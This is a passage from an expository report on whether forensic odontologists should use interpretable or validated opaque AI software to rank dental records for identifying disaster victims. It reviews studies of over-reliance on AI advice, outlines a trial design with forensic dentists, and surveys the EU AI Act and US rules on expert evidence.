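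Their own figures for wrong advice do not support that conclusion. The ranges below are for wrong diagnoses paired with either correct or incorrect explanations.

| Format of the advice | Model right | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first diagnosis) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

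Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the model's reasoning as without it. They were more accurate with the reasoning partly because the model was right more often when it wrote its reasoning out. On the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the team found no significant effect. Reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy in a regression that adjusted for the model's errors, so it may have some benefit of its own, possibly because radiologists accepted more of the correct advice.

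The ranked-list result matters most for identification, because a list of candidates with a short reason for each has the same form. Some of the difference may come from the cases, since the model made different errors in each format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options also looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. An odontologist who did the same after a disaster with no passenger list would overlook the possibility that nobody has reported the victim missing.

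### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this with 731 people, who had to find their way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, as with a highlighted path that people could trace to see whether it crossed a wall. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

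A simple formula shows how this applies to teeth. Let c be the minutes a check takes, q the chance that the system is wrong, d the chance that the check would expose the error, and L the minutes the expert would give up to avoid accepting one wrong candidate. The check is worth making if

c < q × d × L

Suppose the chance of an error (q) is 5% and catching one is worth 300 minutes of the expert's time (L). A full comparison that exposes 95% of errors is then worth 0.05 × 0.95 × 300, or about 14 minutes. In the test by Al-Amad and colleagues, matching by hand took about 25 minutes for each set of remains, so a hurried expert would skip it. Looking up one doubtful tooth on an X-ray might take a minute. If that exposes half the errors, it is worth 7.5 minutes, and the expert would do it.

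In the earlier sample explanation, candidate A's chart records a filling in tooth 25, but that tooth is sound in the body. Checking A's old X-ray would change the decision either way. If the X-ray also shows the filling, the conflict is real and A is almost certainly the wrong person. If it shows a sound tooth, the chart is wrong and A becomes a much stronger candidate. The check is quick only if the X-ray is already in the file. Otherwise somebody has to contact the dentist, which may take days.

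A heat map takes only seconds to look at, but d is usually small. Suppose the map marks the same molar in two X-rays. The odontologist can see a filling in both but can't tell whether the network compared the outlines of the fillings, their brightness or the position of the jaw. Nothing visible in the X-rays would prove the map wrong. A heat map can still direct attention to something useful. Wazzan and colleagues show two hotel rooms in which the map marks the decorative scarves across the beds. A user who looks closely will notice that the scarves have different stripes and reject the match.

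Experiments on other tasks mostly fit this account. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared explanations that mark important features with explanations that show similar examples. When the AI was wrong, marked features made people less accurate than they were without any AI, while examples let them keep their accuracy. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) tested explanations that pair matching patches of two images. People rejected the AI's wrong answers more often with these than with the other explanations. A dental system could pair patches of the two images of each filling in the same way.

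*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared source passages with explanations written by a language model as aids for checking an AI's answers. Both made checking faster, but the explanations were linked to poorer error detection in one condition. A written explanation gives people a partly formed judgement instead of material for judging the answer themselves. An odontologist would therefore probably find two X-rays side by side more useful than a generated paragraph in favour of one candidate.

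Even a list that is easy to check reveals only some errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread, found that one kind of explanation let radiologists verify single lesions but not the logic that combined them into a stage. Radiologists most trusted the explanation that resembled their own clinical reasoning, but this does not prove that it exposed the most errors. Similarly, an odontologist can verify each tooth on a list, but a badly chosen weight could still rank the wrong person first. The list may also draw attention away from the matches. An odontologist who opens only the images for listed conflicts will not notice that two fillings coded F have different outlines.

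Tracing the path through one of the mazes shows whether it is right, but confirming every entry in a dental comparison does not establish identity, because many other people's teeth may match the same entries. An odontologist must also make a full comparison before signing, however good the explanation is. Easy checks therefore help most at the earlier stage, when somebody decides which files to open.

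### Evidence for and against without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which would let people choose the hypotheses to consider and would show them the evidence for and against each one, without recommending one. Most systems instead recommend an answer and then justify it, so people begin by deciding whether to agree.

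One way to calculate this evidence is the *weight of evidence*, which is the same quantity as the points for each tooth in the earlier sample explanation. An evaluative display could present those points like this:

| Candidate | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rare filling in tooth 33 (+1.65); uncommon filling in tooth 44 (+1.06) | Filling in tooth 25 before death but not in the body (−1.88); tooth 36 filled since the last chart (−1.00) |
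| B | Common filling in tooth 36 (+0.23); tooth 25 sound in both records (+0.12) | Tooth 33 filled since the last chart (−1.00) |

The display leaves out the totals and could list the candidates in random order. An odontologist can still work out the ranking by adding up the points, so the display makes the recommendation less prominent without removing it.

Tests of this idea have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared showing people weights of evidence with showing them a recommendation or an explanation alone. People who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system, though under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) then tested showing evidence for and against each option, and found that participants made little use of the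 evidence and that their decisions did not improve significantly.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) asked people in the UK to judge whether a theme was present in a text. It assigned each person to one of five designs, ranging from no AI to evidence without a recommendation, and analysed the responses of 290 people. The study measured sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), as Howard and colleagues did for faces. Performance was similar across the designs, but they biased people's decisions in ways that accuracy alone would not reveal.

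Another way to weaken a recommendation is to delay it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a face recognition program that was right in 92.5% of cases. In one, participants judged each pair of faces first and saw the program's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. They were less likely to accept wrong verdicts than people who saw every verdict immediately, but also less likely to accept correct ones, and their overall performance was about the same. That tradeoff might be worthwhile in identification, because signing off on a wrong identification does more harm than a delay.

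Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for making large numbers of decisions. A sensible combination would be to use the ranking to choose a shortlist, then show the evidence for and against each person on it, with "none of these" as an option. It is still unknown whether this would reduce errors.

### A trial with forensic dentists

A trial could compare four displays, using charts and X-rays from solved cases or consenting living patients so that the answers are known:

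| Display | What the odontologist sees in addition to the records |
|---|---|
| Records only | Six candidates in random order |
| Ranking | The same candidates in ranked order, with scores |
| Ranking with reasons | The ranking, plus every agreement and discrepancy by tooth, with a link to the X-ray |
| Evidence only | The same reasons for each candidate, in random order and without totals |

Comparing results from the second and third displays would measure the effect of the reasons, and comparing the third and fourth would measure the effect of the recommendation. Each odontologist would judge 40 cases, ten with each display. The display used for a given case would vary between odontologists, so that a few difficult cases could not skew the comparison.

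The right person would be first on the list in 20 cases, lower down in ten, and missing in the other ten. Leaving out the right answer has a precedent in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, where physicians received lists of ten possible diagnoses that omitted the correct one in eight of 16 cases.

Planted errors would produce the wrong rankings. In half of these cases, the error would affect a tooth that the explanation lists as a discrepancy. For example, a dentist might have charted a filling one tooth too far back. In the other half, the error would affect a tooth listed as a match. For example, a wrong candidate's chart might omit a filling, so that the tooth seems sound in both records even though the X-ray shows the filling. If the explanations helped only with errors of the first kind, odontologists would be checking the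 discrepancies but trusting the matches.

Other odontologists should try the cases beforehand to confirm that an expert who looks at the right X-ray can find the error. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which gave intensive care doctors some deliberately unsafe advice, first tested its six simulated patients in a pilot with other doctors. The pilot doctors agreed with 93% of the ratings of advice as safe or unsafe.

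The main outcome would be the share of wrong first candidates that odontologists grade as "probable" or "established". Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists followed roughly 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw no ranked list. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20%, each display needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290 judgements of wrong first candidates.

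With five such cases per display, that would take 58 odontologists, if differences in skill largely cancel out because everyone uses all four displays. At 25 minutes per case, each would need about 17 hours. This would be a large study for forensic dentistry, but fingerprint examiners have taken part in larger ones. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a study that assigned 100 pairs of prints to each of 156 examiners.

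A system that is wrong half the time would make odontologists unusually suspicious, so the trial would probably underestimate how many errors they accept in practice. But a realistic error rate would require many more cases. If the first candidate were wrong in only 5% of cases, each odontologist would have to judge 400 cases to see 20 errors.

The trial should also record how often odontologists reject the right person, how long they take and whether they can name the wrong entry. Asking which display they prefer would be a poor substitute. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how well they made decisions with it.

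Explanations would count as helpful in this trial if odontologists accepted fewer wrong candidates without rejecting many more right ones. If the odontologists rejected more of both, the explanations would only have made them more cautious, and an identification board could achieve that more easily by requiring stronger evidence for each grade.

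## Interpretable models or validated black boxes

Trials with doctors give little reason to expect that explanations alone will make experts good at catching errors. An identification board might therefore ask why it should insist on a program its odontologists can follow, instead of choosing the most accurate program and testing it thoroughly. Lawyers and scientists are debating the same question in criminal cases, mostly about DNA mixtures, faces and voices.

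Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, argue that interpretable ("glass box") models, which people can understand, can be at least as accurate as black boxes, so the state should have to justify any black box it uses in a criminal case. Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *The opacity myth*, argue that a court should base its trust in a system on tests showing that it works under the conditions of the case, whether or not the court understands the system.

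### Secret programs and complex programs

Garrett and Rudin use "black box" for two problems. A model may be too complex for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep its workings secret.

*The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) describes a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse DNA mixtures. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the program's secret source code, concerns about its accuracy came to light and the office stopped using it. In 2019 a New York judge ruled that relying on the program had been an error. The judge noted that for mixtures of four or more people, estimates of the chance of a wrong conclusion reached more than 50%.

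This is a good argument for disclosure, but disclosure doesn't require a simple model. Independent experts can test a complex program if they have the code and the data. *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, which Garrett directs, adds that there is no evidence that performance depends on secrecy. Morrison and colleagues also favour openness. They call their kind of system a paragon of transparency because developers can share the software and data and describe the algorithm exactly. Neither side's argument supports an unpublished scoring method like PlassData's.

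The real disagreement is about models that nobody can follow even with the code. Morrison and colleagues deny that their own methods are like this: "They are technology. They are not magic." They know how they built and trained their systems, but that is different from knowing why a network gave one candidate a higher score than another, which an odontologist with a ranking needs to know. Juan Durán of Delft University of Technology and three colleagues from the Netherlands Forensic Institute also defend using such networks, but they accept in *From understanding to justifying* that researchers cannot tell what a network's individual parameters represent or predict its output for slightly altered data.

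### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Garrett and Rudin's answer depends on the type of data. *Tabular data* consist of named quantities, such as a person's age and number of convictions. They write that most modern methods, including very readable ones, are about equally accurate on such data. For images, sound and long texts, neural networks work best, but designers can make some networks partly interpretable.

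The evidence for interpretable models is strongest in predicting whether somebody will be arrested again. Several studies, many from Rudin's own group, found that very small models did this as well as complex ones. One proposed reason is that chance strongly influences such outcomes, so many different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

This reasoning applies less well to identification. A future arrest depends on events that have not happened yet, whereas it is already fixed whether two records come from the same person. If both records are clear and complete, chance has little influence, and a complex model may use details that a simple one misses. Old dental charts with gaps and errors are more like the arrest data.

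Forensic results on tabular data are mixed. In the dental ranking test, the best readable rules performed very close to the neural network. But in estimating the number of contributors to a DNA mixture, the transparent decision tree was clearly less accurate than a less readable model. Someone may yet find a better transparent model for that task, but until then a laboratory that insists on transparency will get more wrong estimates. Because the general rule has exceptions, developers have to build both kinds of model for each task and compare them.

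For images, Garrett and Rudin rely mainly on a 2019 study of a network that identifies bird species. They write that it was as accurate as the opaque networks and showed which features of the bird led to its answer. Birdwatchers might trust it more when they see that it identified a red-bellied woodpecker by its bright red cap.

Identifying a bird's species is easier than identifying a missing person, because birdwatchers already have names for the features that separate species, and a network can learn each species from many photographs. A system that compares X-rays may have only one or two images of each person, and has to detect a difference in the outline of a single filling. The face recognition network that compares patches is closer to forensic work and lost almost no accuracy, but how it judges two patches remains hidden. The bird network has the same limitation, since pointing to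 the red cap doesn't explain how the network recognised it. Image models can thus be both accurate and interpretable, but only in a weaker sense of "interpretable" than the one that applies to a dental chart.

Garrett and Rudin also argue that black boxes do worse in practice because criminal justice records are full of errors, and users can't detect these errors if they don't know how the model used them. They report that typing errors in the data for models that predict reoffending have badly affected people's lives. This argument applies well to dental charts, which also contain many errors. But examples of harm don't show how many more errors people catch with a readable model, and the trials with doctors suggest the number may be small.

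The less accurate a readable program is compared with an opaque one, the more of its errors odontologists must catch to make up the difference. Suppose that an opaque program ranks the wrong person first for 20 of 1,000 bodies and that odontologists catch half of these errors, leaving 10. If a readable program makes 40 such errors, they must catch more than 30 to leave fewer than 10. If it makes only 22, they must catch more than 12. The gap in accuracy seems to be small for coded charts, so a modest improvement in checking should be enough to justify a readable program there. Nobody has demonstrated the much bigger improvement that a large gap would require.

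### What testing can justify

Morrison and colleagues want courts to ask whether anybody has validated a system under conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether the results show that it works well enough under those conditions. They agree with the statistician James Curran that an expert must use the best available methods, even when others are easier to explain. They add that neither the US nor the English rules on expert evidence mention explainability as a consideration for admitting a method.

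Ypma, Ramos and Meuwly (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Forensic Sciences*, offer a chemical analogy that supports this view. To compare two glass fragments, examiners use an instrument that vaporises a speck of each with a laser and measures the elements in it. Few lawyers could follow an explanation of how the instrument works, but courts trust the results, largely because laboratories have validated the method and an accreditation body has approved it. Ypma and colleagues conclude that explanation is desirable but validation is necessary. They point out that a trained network can be tested because it always gives the same output for the same input.

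The analogy shows that a judge can rely on a method without understanding it, but not that nobody needs to understand it. Chemists know how the instrument works and can predict which samples might give a wrong result, while nobody can do this reliably for a large neural network. Ypma and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Researchers have made image networks give wrong answers by adding noise that people cannot see, even though the networks had done very well in ordinary tests. Nobody is likely to doctor a missing person's X-ray like this, but the example suggests that networks can have weaknesses nobody thought to test for. Forensic material varies a great deal, and when a network does badly on new material, it is hard to find out why.

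Morrison and colleagues also argue that human judgement is opaque. Examiners rely on perception and experience that they cannot fully describe, and hardly anyone validates their judgement under the conditions of a case. For example, the radiologists and odontologists who matched dental X-rays without an error reported using different features. This is a strong argument for testing odontologists but a weaker one for opaque software, because in disaster work the odontologist still makes the decision, so the software adds a second unexplained judgement. Colleagues can also ask the odontologist to point out the fillings that agree and then check them on the X-rays, even if those fillings were not what led the odontologist to the decision.

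Testing must also match the way people use the system. A test of how often a program ranks the right person first does not show that its scores are sound evidence of identity. Morrison, Ypma and Durán write mainly about programs that calculate a likelihood ratio for one comparison. *A strawman with machine learning for a brain* (Morrison, Ramos and colleagues, 2022) points to a growing number of studies that validate such programs under casework conditions.

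Even a program that only provides leads can do harm. Garrett and Rudin report that the FBI resisted calls to audit its face recognition, arguing that a result was only an investigative lead. A New Jersey court later observed that if police build a photo line-up around a mistaken lead, the witness cannot choose the actual perpetrator. Similarly, an odontologist cannot choose the right person from a list that omits them.

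Both sides have a professional interest in the outcome. Morrison and colleagues develop the kind of system they defend, and Rudin develops interpretable models. The papers on the validation side are also less independent than they seem, because two of Durán's co-authors, including Ypma, have published with Morrison.

In March 2026, Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* quoted Garrett as saying that governments must choose between "interpretable, well-tested AI" and "black box AI, of uncertain reliability". This leaves out the well-tested black box, which Morrison and colleagues defend. Garrett treats the lack of testing as a separate concern, and he and Rudin are writing another article about it. Both sides want tests but disagree about whether good test results are enough.

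### A model that scored well and deserved no belief

Durán and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor explanation is enough alone. Their theory, *computational reliabilism*, is that people are justified in believing a program's output if they have good reasons to think the process behind it is reliable. For example, most people who take an umbrella because of a weather forecast don't understand the calculations behind it, but they have reasons to trust the forecast.

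The theory sorts such reasons, or *reliability indicators*, into three types. The last column applies them to a dental ranking.

| Type | Examples | For a dental ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Error rates, calibration, representative test data, careful programming | Tests on charts with the gaps and errors that real ones have |
| Scientific | Established knowledge that the input can reveal the output | Evidence that dental patterns differ between people and change in known ways |
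| Social | Peer review, standards, open debate, certified users | Odontologists outside the company have examined the method |

Durán and colleagues illustrate the theory with a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, whose neural network sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. Its accuracy was about 90%, though Durán and colleagues give 89.51% in one place and approximately 95% in another. They think Wu and Zhang could have explained the network's decisions by naming facial traits, such as the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose.

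They still see no reason to believe the network's output. The scientific indicators are missing, because no accepted theory links faces to crime and the idea comes from discredited pseudoscience. The study had not gone through peer review. The technical indicators are poor, because law enforcement supplied the photographs of criminals while the others came from the web, so the network may have learned to tell the two kinds of photograph apart. Convictions are also an unreliable measure of who is a criminal, since some result from forced confessions or biased policing.

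The example shows that a high score can be worthless. It counts less against Morrison and colleagues, who ask for tests under realistic conditions. Accuracy might well have fallen sharply if both groups' photographs had come from the same source.

The example does not refute every argument for explanations either. If the network relied on lighting or facial expressions, an explanation about eyes and noses would have been unfaithful, and a faithful one could have exposed the flaw. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues more generally that faithfulness is essential when people use an explanation as evidence of why a model behaved as it did.

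Explanations therefore need testing too, but researchers rarely test them. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports the figure in its title and warns that even experts who helped design an explanation can greatly overestimate how well they understand it.

Durán and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theory. Some indicators may be unavailable, for instance because a company keeps its method secret, and the few that are available can then have too much influence. There is also no objective way to weigh the indicators against each other. One expert may prefer a more accurate program and another a program that outsiders have examined more closely, and the theory cannot resolve the disagreement. The theory does leave room for explanations, since Durán and colleagues count a full account of how an algorithm works as a further reason to believe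 it.

### Knowing what to test

For *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, Swofford and Champod (2022) interviewed 15 prominent people in the American justice system, three from each of five groups: laboratory managers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and academic scholars. All five groups wanted algorithms to pass performance tests. The scholars, defence lawyers, judges and some managers added that somebody has to understand an algorithm's design to know where it is likely to fail and choose the right tests.

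The best objection to relying on validation alone is that nobody knows where an opaque system might fail, so the tests would have to be very broad. The scholar who raised it accepted that reliability testing could in theory justify such a system, but doubted that anyone could carry out tests that broad. The laboratory managers were the most willing to use opaque systems if these performed better than the alternatives.

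Morrison and colleagues object that one interview question was leading because it described machine learning methods as often "black boxes" even to their developers. The wording may well have made the interviewees more sceptical, and 15 people are too few to represent their professions anyway. But the argument about test design doesn't depend on how many people agree with it.

It applies less strongly to coded dental charts than to images. Odontologists already know many of the ways charts go wrong, such as a filling recorded on the neighbouring tooth, a missing page, an old record, or a child's mixture of milk and permanent teeth. Testers can alter charts to create each of these problems and measure how well any program handles them, including an opaque one. Nobody has a similar list for a network that compares X-rays.

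### When a charting error puts the wrong person first

An example shows how much each approach can help the expert. Suppose candidate A is the right person, but A's dentist recorded a filling in tooth 37 that was really in tooth 36. Candidate B is somebody else, and B's file has no information about tooth 33. The table uses the same codes and points as the earlier sample explanation. All other teeth count equally for both candidates.

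| Tooth | Body | A before death | B before death | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | F | F | N | +1.65 | 0 |
| 44 | F | F | F | +1.06 | +1.06 |
| 36 | F | V | F | −1.00 | +0.23 |
| 37 | V | F | V | −1.64 | +0.36 |
| **Total** | | | | **+0.07** | **+1.65** |

B leads by 1.58 points, so the evidence for B looks about 38 times as strong as the evidence for A. Suppose also that the program has passed a good validation test, ranking the right person first in 900 of 1,000 similar cases.

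That result helps the operation choose a program and decide how many candidates an odontologist should examine. From it, the odontologist knows that about one first-ranked candidate in ten is wrong, but not whether B is one of them. In forensic work, Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution with techniques that cannot give the true reasons for a decision, partly because checking such techniques depends on this kind of statistic.

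More detailed statistics would help. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), on the problems public defenders have in scrutinising AI, cites research in which pathologists wanted to know how an AI assistant performed in known difficult cases as well as overall. For dental rankings, testers could report separate results for cases in which the second candidate conflicts with the body on two neighbouring teeth. If the right person came first in only 11 of 20 such cases, the odontologist would know to look closely at A. But figures for smaller groups are less certain. With 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

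Testers could also move one filling to the neighbouring tooth in each of 1,000 charts and count how often the right person is no longer ranked first. This would measure how vulnerable the program is to such errors, but it wouldn't show whether A's chart contains one.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either, because even a perfectly calibrated program can put the wrong person first. B's total of 1.65 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 45. If the program is well calibrated, a ratio of 45 occurs 45 times as often among true pairs as among false ones, but it still occurs among false pairs, and the pair with B is one of them.

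The itemised explanation shows that A is behind because of two neighbouring teeth, and that one mistake by the dentist could account for both. If the filling belongs in tooth 36, A's total rises to 3.30 and A leads by 1.65 points. The odontologist now has a reason to look for an old X-ray of those two molars.

The explanation also shows that the program wrongly treats the two discrepancies as unrelated, a flaw that the overall success rate of 90% would not have revealed. If 1% of charts contain this charting slip, as in the earlier calculation, the two teeth together should lower A's score by 1.40 points instead of 2.64. B's lead then shrinks to 0.34 points, a factor of about 2, even before anyone looks at an X-ray.

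But the figure of 1% has to come from studies of real charts, not from the explanation. The explanation could also lead an odontologist to excuse a real conflict. If the two teeth were independent, about a quarter of unrelated bodies would differ from A's chart on these teeth in exactly this way (0.585 × 0.433 = 0.25). Without the X-ray, the slip is only a possibility. The operation would need to test the odontologists and the program together to learn whether reconsidering conflicts in this way corrects more errors than it causes.

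For coded charts, an opaque program combined with a search could give the odontologist most of the same help. Anyone who compares the two charts can see the conflicts, whichever program produced the ranking. Software can also search for the decisive entries by changing A's chart and running the model again. With 28 teeth and seven codes, there are 28 × 6 = 168 ways to change one tooth and 13,608 ways to change two. A computer could try them all quickly and report that moving the filling would put A first. That report would be faithful because it comes from the model's own output. However, the mistaken assumption about neighbouring teeth would be harder to find in an opaque program.

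The search works less well for X-rays because there is no short list of changes to try. A program would have to generate an image with the filling moved to the next tooth, and the network might react to traces of the editing instead of the filling. With an opaque image system, the odontologist would have to find the discrepancy by comparing the X-rays as if there were no ranking.

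## What law and forensic standards require before sign-off

The law offers little help to an operation choosing between a readable program and a well-tested opaque one. As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the US federal rules of evidence require a disaster team to explain a dental ranking. The Act's strictest duties do not apply yet and may never cover the identification of the dead. The US rules apply only when someone offers evidence in court.

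The main texts, which differ in legal force, are the AI Act, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), Federal Rules of Evidence 702 and 707, INTERPOL's victim identification guide, and ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science.

| Text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, but the duties apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
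| ALTAI | Voluntary checklist from 2020 |
| Rule 702, on expert evidence | Binding in US federal courts |
| Rule 707, on AI output offered without an expert | Draft |
| INTERPOL's guide | Guidance, unless a country or an operation makes it binding |
| ISO 21043 | Voluntary, unless a law, contract or accreditation body requires it |

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed these duties and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A program that ranks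 dental charts is a stand-alone system, so the December 2027 date applies if the Act covers it.

Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may fail. They must also describe any technical means of explaining an output, but only "where applicable". An opaque program with accurate instructions and good test results could therefore comply.

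The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output in any particular case, and stop the system. It mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account when they are available.

A dental program that gives an unexplained score might not meet the duty on interpretation, because an odontologist who cannot tell whether a "Prop. score" is a probability is unlikely to interpret it correctly. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The participants in Carragher and Hancock's experiment knew that the system made errors and still accepted some of them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard yet for when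 oversight is effective.

The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, given in one of the Act's explanatory recitals (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person concerned.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. Police run many disaster operations, but police involvement alone does not exempt them. A law must provide for the exception, and the Act defines law enforcement by its connection with crime and public security. Identifying flood victims is therefore unlikely to qualify, although identifying victims of a terrorist attack might.

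The word "separately" also does not specify how independent the two people have to be. The same recital allows the person operating the system to be one of them, and the Article does not forbid the second person from seeing the ranking. Two odontologists who start from the same first-ranked candidate could comply with the rule and still share a bias.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation from the deployer of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems, EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where other EU law does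 not already provide the same right.

A mother who doubts that officials have given her the right remains might try to use this Article. It protects an affected person "subject to" a decision, and because this decision is about her child's identity, a court would have to decide whether she qualifies. If she does, she could learn that software proposed the match and which evidence the experts relied on, but not necessarily how many points each tooth contributed.

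### Whether identifying the dead is high-risk

ALTAI is a list of questions for developers to ask themselves, and it does not sort systems into legal risk classes. An EU expert group published it in July 2020, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues describe ALTAI as part of the AI regulation and attribute the high-risk classification to it. They assume that dental ranking is high-risk because it is a biometric method for identifying people.

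The checklist is still useful for judging software. It covers human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental effects, and accountability. Villegas-Yeguas and colleagues apply it to dental programs and object that most do not explain how they reach their results, have no audits, and rely on data whose origin outsiders do not know. They also object that no public study shows how far down the candidate list an expert should read to find the right person with a given certainty. An operation can raise these points with a software company regardless of what the law requires.

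The legal answer depends on the Act, and for the dead it is probably no, at least under the heading that seems to fit best.

The EU AI Act applies only if the program is an AI system. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Another recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Adams and Aschheim's order looks like such a rule, while a neural network clearly falls within the definition. The learned linear formula is harder to classify, because an odontologist can apply it by hand but a program found its weights from data. The Act may therefore exclude some of the programs that are easiest to explain.

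The most obvious high-risk category is remote biometric identification, which the Act describes as identifying people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric data are personal data, such as facial images or fingerprints, obtained by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. The Act takes its definition of personal data from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which does not apply to the dead, although member states may make their own rules for them. A record taken from a dead body is therefore probably not biometric data under the Act.

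It is also unclear whether a dental chart meets the definition. The chart mostly records treatment, such as fillings and crowns, and writing codes on it may not count as the kind of processing the definition covers. A program that compares faces or X-rays would fit the definition better.

Caution is needed because some of the people reported missing after a disaster are alive, and their antemortem records are personal data even if the records from the bodies are not. The same software may also identify living people. If a hospital uses face recognition to find out who an unconscious patient is, both sides of the comparison involve living people, and the argument about the dead does not apply. A developer who sells one program for both purposes would have to meet the high-risk duties at least for its use on the living.

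Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* also places forensic AI under the Act's headings for law enforcement and the administration of justice. These headings fit software used against suspects better than software used for disaster victims. The law enforcement heading includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, which a ranking of missing people does not do. The justice heading covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and apply the law to them. A ranking program might come under it in a country where a judge or a coroner with judicial powers decides on identity.

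A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it only performs a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Ranking software can influence the outcome even though the odontologist makes the identification afterwards, which weakens any claim its developers might make to this exemption. If the odontologist examines only the first six candidates, for example, and the software ranks the right person seventh, nobody will examine that person's file.

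Official guidance may settle some of this. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification. Such guidelines do not bind courts, but developers would probably follow them.

### Expert evidence in US courts

Under Rule 702, the side that calls an odontologist as an expert in a US federal court must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that a 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule because many courts had been leaving reliability to the jury.

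Courts judge reliability using questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski (2026), in *When algorithms testify*, list them for DNA evidence: whether the method can be tested, has been peer reviewed, has a known error rate, has standards governing its use, and is generally accepted by the relevant scientists. Some state courts still use the older *Frye* test, which considers only general acceptance.

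Two dental ranking methods would do well on different questions:

| Question | Reordered criteria | KMD PlassData DVI |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders test and review the method? | Yes, the whole rule is public | Only by running the program, since the scoring method is secret |
| Is the error rate known? | Partly: average position 2.14 among 42 candidates, with the right person always present | No public study |
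| Are there standards for its use? | Seven codes and a lookup table | INTERPOL's forms |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Too new to tell | Probably the most widely used program |

The secret method might therefore do better than the published one under the *Frye* test. This is a reason not to treat a court's acceptance of a program as proof that it works.

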